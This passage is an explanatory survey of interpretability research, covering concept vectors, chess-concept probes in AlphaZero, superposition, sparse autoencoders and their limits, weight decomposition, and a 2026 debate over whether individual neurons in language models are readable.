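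Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while for cucumbers some relied more on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The comparison gave TCAV an advantage, because its user names the two concepts in advance and nobody in the study had to interpret its scores.

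In two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed that "red" mattered for fire engines and showed that "female" was highly relevant to aprons. In a network that graded a diabetic eye disease, it showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate cases also raised the score for mild ones. This was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

The direction still depends on which pictures the user chooses. Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. It ranked pinstripes highest, so it evidently also reflected something about suits or ties.

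### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a harder test of whether networks learn human concepts than a network trained on human language or labels, because it learned chess by playing against itself. It used no human games and became stronger than any person. Its network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network at every block and at many stages of training. Each concept was a function that computes a number from a chess position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation combines terms such as king safety and mobility. The team wrote another 116, such as whether a player has both bishops. For most concepts, they fitted linear probes to about 100,000 positions from human games and tested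 them on 30,000 others. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that kept most of a probe's weights at zero.

As controls, the researchers also probed the raw board and tried to predict random numbers. They reported r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards after 64,000 of the million training steps. Many concepts began to emerge around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. For a few concepts, many of them about pawns, r² stayed near zero.

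The probes' mistakes were informative too. White could capture Black's queen in each of the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score in White's favour. AlphaZero's network apparently takes such captures into account. Stockfish's score doesn't need to, because Stockfish's search will find them.

For threats and some other concepts, r² peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. The network may discard this information after using it or encode it in a way a linear probe cannot detect. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that regularly accompanies it.

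This study could find only concepts that people had already written down. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people might not know. They took positions where one version of AlphaZero and a considerably stronger one chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected. They then looked for a direction, with as few non-zero weights as possible, along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected ones at every step.

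The researchers filtered these directions in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on the concept's own positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
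- **Is it new to people?** They recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the first set. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The result suggests that a direction inside a network can help strong players learn something useful, though four people are too few to estimate how often this would work. The novelty filter is also indirect, because it measures whether a concept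 fits the activations from one sample of human games, not whether any player has ever known it.

### Probes on language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often probe language models to detect or change behaviour as well as to study representations. *LPASS* (2025) applies linear probes to compressed language models for finding software vulnerabilities. It also lists studies that used probes to investigate hallucinations and to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

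The checks from 2019 and 2020 remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random parts of speech to words, as Hewitt and Liang did, because a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about its role in the sentence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description length.

A control works only if it rules out the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the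 same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled labels, so they had detected some difference between successful and unsuccessful states beyond position.

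## What if features do not line up with single neurons?

A probe can find a direction only for a concept someone has already thought of, and naming single units fails when a unit responds to several things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The pictures synthesised for this unit showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not responding to something cats and cars have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

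Polysemantic units also make the weights between them hard to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

### Three features in two units

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks store extra features in such directions, with some interference between them.

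The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are on. Units here can be negative, like entries in the residual stream. The next layer reads out a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction.

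If only A is on, the activations are (1, 0) and the read-outs for A, B and C are (1, −0.5, −0.5). After a ReLU they are (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If A and B are both on, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the read-outs are (0.5, 0.5, −1), so after the ReLU A and B each appear at half strength. If all three are on, their directions cancel and both activations are zero. Neither unit has a single meaning, since the first changes when any of the three features is on and the second changes with both B and C.

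Whether this packing is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, and the error is the sum of squared differences between the read-outs and the true values. The alternative is to give A and B one unit each and always guess C's average value.

| p | Average error, three features packed | Average error, C dropped |
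|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Packing is better whenever each feature is on less than a third of the time. When each feature is on 1% of the time, packing's error is about 65 times smaller.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then only 72 degrees apart, so one feature produces a small positive read-out for its neighbours, which a negative bias can remove. Networks without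 the ReLU never stored more features than they had units.

Real features are probably sparse too. Most words in a text, for instance, have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. But the experiments used tiny networks and invented data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does store features in superposition, a researcher can try to recover their directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation list x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for each of m features,

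fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and its decoder rebuilds the layer's activations from them:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and c is a constant list. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero. Training uses no labels, so people name the features afterwards, usually from the inputs that activate them.

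Without the sparsity term, the problem has no unique solution. In the three-feature example, A + B + C = 0, so A alone gives the same activations as 2A + B + C. The total feature activation is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for A alone.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size m, which is usually much larger than the number of units. More powerful methods for finding sparse sums exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried these might recover features the network itself could not access. An autoencoder's encoder resembles an ordinary MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the network is.

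The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true activation is 1, (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Several variants avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature, set activations below it to zero and leave those above it unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU.

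### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Some of its features responded to a recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, that no single neuron represented. The researchers judged the typical feature interpretable, but they had no satisfactory way to measure whether an autoencoder had worked.

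*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently reached similar conclusions. It used the description scores that OpenAI had developed for neurons, including a stricter version based only on randomly chosen passages. The stricter version gave much lower scores, but the learned features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

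Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working features.

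The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that it activated on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had learned only from text. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so its name describes only the strongest activations. The same problem arises when researchers name a unit after its top images.

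The researchers also steered the model by amplifying the feature, which made it bring the bridge into most of its answers. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration that ran for 24 hours, recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Steering shows that a direction can affect what the model writes, which top examples alone cannot show, but it does not establish that the unmodified model uses the feature in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction can have unintended effects, because it removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Adding only the change in the feature to the original activations avoids that problem.

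### Features that split or disappear

The sparsity term penalizes total feature activation, and the features that minimize this penalty may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose a model stores "bridge" and "San Francisco" as two directions at right angles. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge turns both on at a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature halfway between them could reconstruct the same activations with a value of 1.41. An autoencoder with room in its dictionary will tend to add this feature, and its general "bridge" feature may then stay off for text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

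Researchers call this absorption because a specialised feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. Anyone who used the "bridge" feature to find text about bridges would miss some of the most obvious examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, perhaps one for railway bridges and another for footbridges. The number of features in a dictionary therefore does not show how many things the network has learned.

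Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, which encourages the small ones to hold the general features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered this a substantial improvement but were pessimistic about fixing all the method's flaws.

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can also learn different features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite several studies that found that results depend heavily on the random starting weights and training settings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can behave well without having reproducible features. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect that run more than the network. Features that recur are more likely to be real, but their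 names may still be wrong.

### Do the features beat a plain probe?

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests from 2025, evaluates autoencoders in several ways. For its interpretability score, a language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). Other tests measure how well a few features can detect a given concept, or check whether changing features alters one fact in the model without disturbing others.

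A harder test is whether autoencoders outperform simpler methods on useful tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with ordinary probes on the layer's activations, including in conditions that might favour a small set of meaningful features, such as few labelled examples or very unequal class sizes. Averaged over the datasets, logistic regression on the raw activations did better in every condition. Autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Autoencoders also helped to expose spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but the paper reports that simpler methods achieved similar results.

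Google DeepMind researchers tested whether features could detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on prompts that included some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards), then tested the probes on prompts with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a harmful text to be repeated in capital letters. If the autoencoder had isolated the right concepts, a probe that used only a few features should have ignored superficial cues and classified new prompts accurately.

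Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction was also significantly worse than one on the original activations, so the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct contained useful information about harmful intent.

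Smith and colleagues did find one practical benefit. The features helped them quickly notice that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team reduced its work on autoencoders after its negative results, but still considered the method useful for exploring a model.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar comparison for steering. In a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language, a direction calculated as the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation with autoencoder features scored 42.3. They caution that the two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the autoencoder.

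### Is probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the probing experiments did not test the main claim about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect decomposition of a model's activations might not give better classifiers than ordinary probes, because a good classifier doesn't have to rely on only a few human-readable concepts. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the researchers started from their own definition of harmful intent. If the model used a slightly different concept, an autoencoder could find the model's version and still perform worse than a probe trained on the researchers' definition.

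These objections make poor probing results weaker evidence of a poor decomposition. They do not explain why the reconstruction lost relevant information, which is a failure at the task the autoencoder was trained to do. The Google DeepMind researchers answered that they had changed their minds not only because of one experiment but also because of negative results on other tasks, problems such as absorption, and how few practical successes there were after so much work.

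Marks proposed testing autoencoders on tasks where labelled data cannot isolate the unwanted cue. In one such task, a classifier that predicts people's occupations from biographies also relies on gender. A researcher can read the feature descriptions and remove the features related to gender, without the examples separating gender from occupation that a probe would need. But deleting gendered words also worked well, as Marks acknowledged, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

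Both sides largely agreed that autoencoders have a modest role. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compared them to clustering algorithms, which can produce useful groupings without identifying the "true" ones. On this reasonable reading of the evidence, a feature found by an autoencoder is a hypothesis to test in some other way.

### Good scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether high scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they ran the trained models with random noise in place of the numbers that normally represent each token, so the same token had a different representation each time it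 appeared.

In the larger models, feature descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The control scored near chance, so the test did not produce high scores for everything. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, consistent with the difference Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer transformer.

But features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while those in the random networks still responded to only one token or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to describe and can get a high score even if the network has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify.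 Their result shows that one cannot tell from an average description score what training added, but it does not show that features from trained networks are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They tested three versions: one with the encoder's weights fixed at random values, one with the decoder's directions fixed at random, and one whose directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The limited-movement version is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6. Even so, a researcher could not tell from the standard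 scores that much of the dictionary was random.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations where the true features were known. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

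The researchers had set all four to use about 20 features at a time, which matched the data, and they attribute TopK's better recovery to its strict limit on every input. But TopK needs the right limit. In a different artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, its recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the limit rose from 20 features to 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real network. Artificial data built from random directions may also be harder or easier than real activations, so these percentages don't estimate what share of the features in Claude or Gemma an autoencoder finds. They do show that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

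### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Another approach is to break up the network's weights. Pieces of the weights should be closer to the network's actual mechanisms than activations are, because the weights carry out the calculation, while activations show what is present in a layer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time.

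*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) developed this into adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder. Each piece has two fixed directions, v and u, and adds (v · x)u to the matrix's output, where x is the incoming activation vector. A separate network estimates each piece's importance for the current token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a number between its estimated importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. VPD chooses some of these numbers at random and searches for others that would change the model's output most.

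A piece with an importance of 0 must therefore be harmless whether on, off or partly on. This discourages feature splitting. If the method divided one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important for each input, switching on the others would make the output too large. In a test, the number of pieces in use stayed about the same as the number available rose from half to four times the usual number. Transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, used more features as their dictionaries grew.

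The main experiment used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token. Some attention pieces had clear roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Most of the pieces that determine where attention goes had weights spread over several attention heads. These results are useful because autoencoders and transcoders have had difficulty with attention layers. The researchers also edited pieces by hand to change how the model predicted emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small later experiment, reports that performance improved after fine-tuning only the piece whose description mentioned German exclusively.

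The decomposition is only approximate. When the researchers scaled every piece by its estimated importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 9% of its training. Its output stayed fairly close to the original's after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, but not after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable. With each method's usual training, VPD reconstructed the model with fewer active parts than transcoders did. That advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training goals, although VPD depended less on the particular goal it had trained on.

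In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers described their method as more or less ready for models that people care about. But its results so far come from small models, and a commenter on the paper noted that the method would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if the network used them all on every token.

### Training the network to be readable

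Before turning to autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a network with sparse activations from the start. They found that units could be polysemantic even without superposition.

Their explanation uses a language model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains one of four equally common features, and each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always narrows the choice to two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites other work in which polysemantic units arose by chance even though there were enough units for every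 feature.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, but a partial success may still be useful. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a transformer with many more neurons than usual and let only a few be active at once. GPT-4o mini described 100 of these neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 66.7% for an equally wide model without the limit, 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 50% for guessing. The comparison with the equally wide model suggests that the improvement came from sparsity rather than the extra neurons. Given the results on random networks, though, a version with untrained weights would be a valuable control. Other researchers argued in 2026 that superposition was the wrong diagnosis.

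## Are neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata helped build the case that single neurons are hard to read by co-writing *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's project to describe neurons with GPT-4. On 15 October 2026, he withdrew much of that case in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the classic polysemantic neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons in current language models. He called this a working hypothesis.

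Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools and stands to gain if customers believe that models can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about buying Goodfire or working with it.

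The argument about whether neurons are readable mixes three claims. The first is that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matter for any given token. The second is that they are describable, meaning that a short phrase is enough to predict when a neuron activates. The third and most ambitious is that people understand the network, including how its neurons work together to produce its behaviour. The first two claims could be true of a network that nobody understands.

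### Cats, cars and dogs

Nick Cammarata now thinks that the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate the unit, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. His team kept the activations of synthesised images close to those of real photographs, and looked at what lowers the unit's activation as well as what raises it. He attributes the whiskers and fur in the older pictures to the search that produced them, which tends to add parts of cats and dogs because ImageNet contains so many of them.

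*Zoom In* also described a car unit that seemed to pass its information to several dog units in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, interpreted it as superposition, in which the network stored "car" among units with other functions and later units would read it out again. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads out that combination. Leiphone reports that he ablated and traced the connections and concluded that the "dog" units respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including a car seen from the front. He knows of no other published circuit of the kind superposition would predict.

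The V-shape account has the advantage of covering foxes and flames, which nobody would expect from "cats or cars". But people can often find something in common among pictures they have already seen. A fairer test would give one group of people the description "V shapes" and another group "cats' faces and car fronts", then ask both to predict the unit's activation on new photographs.

### Retraining InceptionV1

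Almost every unit in InceptionV1's last layer had looked incoherent. Cammarata attributes this mainly to the network's architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and partly to weak visualisation tools. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

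He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the small versions should respond to unrelated things. Cammarata reports that they responded to broader concepts instead, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In a harsher test that Leiphone describes, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing detectors for ten different angles.

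These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any network with too few neurons will pack features arbitrarily. They are less informative about rare features. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, packing helped only with features that seldom occurred together. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, whereas a language model may need to store facts about a person whose name appears once in millions of words.

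Earlier evidence also points the other way. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people could predict the activity of units in newer image classifiers no better than that of units in InceptionV1. Their participants saw only a few example images, so better tools may account for some of the difference. Still, "easy to interpret" is a judgement, so running the same prediction test on Cammarata's retrained networks would be useful.

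### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Some neurons do respond to several things. Cammarata explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they also began responding to things related to what they already detected.

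Under superposition, a neuron's meanings share the neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so a researcher who knows one meaning can infer almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, each meaning is linked to an earlier one, so a researcher who knows the links has a better chance of guessing what the neuron will respond to next.

Such explanations are risky because a chain of associations can join nearly any two concepts. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If a researcher made up that chain after seeing flowers and broccoli among the top images, it would be very weak evidence. It would be much stronger if saved copies of the network showed the neuron acquiring the responses in that order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way during training,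 and that the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

### What the 90% figure counts

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It counts neuron poles, which are the positive and negative activations of a neuron taken separately. Many current models have neurons with two poles because they multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream:

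activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the activation stays close to zero either way. A strongly negative activation adds the reverse of the neuron's usual output to the stream, so it can have its own meaning.

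Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The figures from 2023 were much lower. OpenAI's project, by its most generous measure, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

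The striking difference between these results is not a direct measure of progress, because the studies used different models and tools. The older studies also rated whole neurons, while the new audit rates positive and negative activations separately. If a neuron's positive activations meant "Titanic" and its negative ones meant "recipes", the audit would count two poles with one meaning each, while a rater looking at the whole neuron might call it polysemantic.

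Cammarata warns against relying too much on the number, which he included because early reviewers wanted a rough guide. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, since a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also depends on what counts as one job, and that judgment relies on the theory the audit is meant to support. Anyone who accepts "do it yourself" as an offshoot of "iy" will find fewer neurons with unrelated jobs. The audit can also overcount unrelated jobs. Its software listed some for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

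### How many neurons does a token need?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Cammarata did. Their January paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of components as the features of sparse autoencoders. That removes one reason to train an autoencoder before tracing how a model reaches an output.

A companion study to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in all. At each layer, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of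 how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. If the initial loss were 2, that increase would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average.

The experiment left each layer's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the shared expert's neurons too and found that the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the team ranked all the active neurons together, it could keep 12% of them and stay within the same 2.9% limit.

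The team then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within that limit. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply.

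| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processed one token would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect description. Part of the increase may come from the limit itself, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes 2.9% of it a stricter limit in absolute terms. That seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise.

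inneratom-ai also found that neurons inside experts can look more selective than they are. A neuron that responds to any capital letter would appear to detect German nouns if the router sent it only German text. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method in place of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Nor has it yet tested the 90% claim. Its title goes further than its results, since a model can use a great many neurons per token and still have a single clear job for each.

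### Does a short description capture a neuron?

For each strong activation of a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones used the result. They then grouped the activations by the similarity of these small circuits, rather than of the texts, and called each group a mode. Two texts on different subjects therefore belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. In an appendix, they describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

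AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Putting these estimates in place of an ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
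- **Synthesis.** From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the least demanding of these. As with OpenAI's scores in 2023, random passages rarely expose a description that is too broad. Accuracy of 95% is also weaker evidence for a neuron that is seldom active. If one passage in a thousand activates the neuron, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, it will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flags correctly.

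Simulation is more convincing, because a vague description would give poor estimates, which would affect the rest of the network. But the 73% is a share of the restorable damage only. If 80% of the damage from an ablation were restorable, the descriptions would have repaired 58% of the total. The synthesis test shows that the descriptions identify something that drives the neuron, but it cannot show what else drives it.

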